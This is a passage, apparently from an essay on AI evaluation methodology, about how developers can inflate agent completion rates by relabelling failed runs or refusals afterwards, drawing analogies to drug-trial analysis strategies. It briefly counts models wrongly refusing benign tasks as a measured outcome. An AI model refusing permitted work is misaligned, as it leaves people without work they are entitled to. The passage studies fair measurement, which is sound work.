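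A harder objection to answer is that more categories leave more room for favourable classification. After seeing the results, a developer could call 10 of the 20 failed runs "technical faults", leave them out along with the refusals, and report 60 of 70, or 86%. Drug trials offer some support for this objection. Fleming and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers in many trials, influenced by the E9(R1) guideline, have proposed analysing their main results with the "while on treatment", "hypothetical" or "principal stratum" strategies, which all use information from after patients were assigned to a treatment. Researchers who had careful terms for interrupted treatment evidently still chose questionable analyses, even when they named them in advance.

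Always dividing by the total number of runs removes much of the temptation to relabel them. Relabelling failures or refusals cannot raise the completion rate above 60 out of 100 if the test for completion stays the same. The share of benign tasks refused is easier to manipulate. If the developer decides afterwards that 6 of the 12 wrong refusals were right, this share falls from 13% (12 of 92) to 7% (6 of 86). Labelling the tasks beforehand prevents this. Publishing the count in every category lets outsiders recalculate the rates with their own definitions.

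But no evaluator will foresee every way a run can end. Drug researchers also haven't settled how many events to plan for. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a list of queries about the guideline, reports no consensus on whether to choose events by how likely they are or by how much they matter to patients. It adds that some researchers see the treatment policy strategy as different from the others because it can cover unlisted events. An evaluator can similarly cover unlisted endings with a default rule that keeps those runs in the total and counts them as completed only if the task was done.
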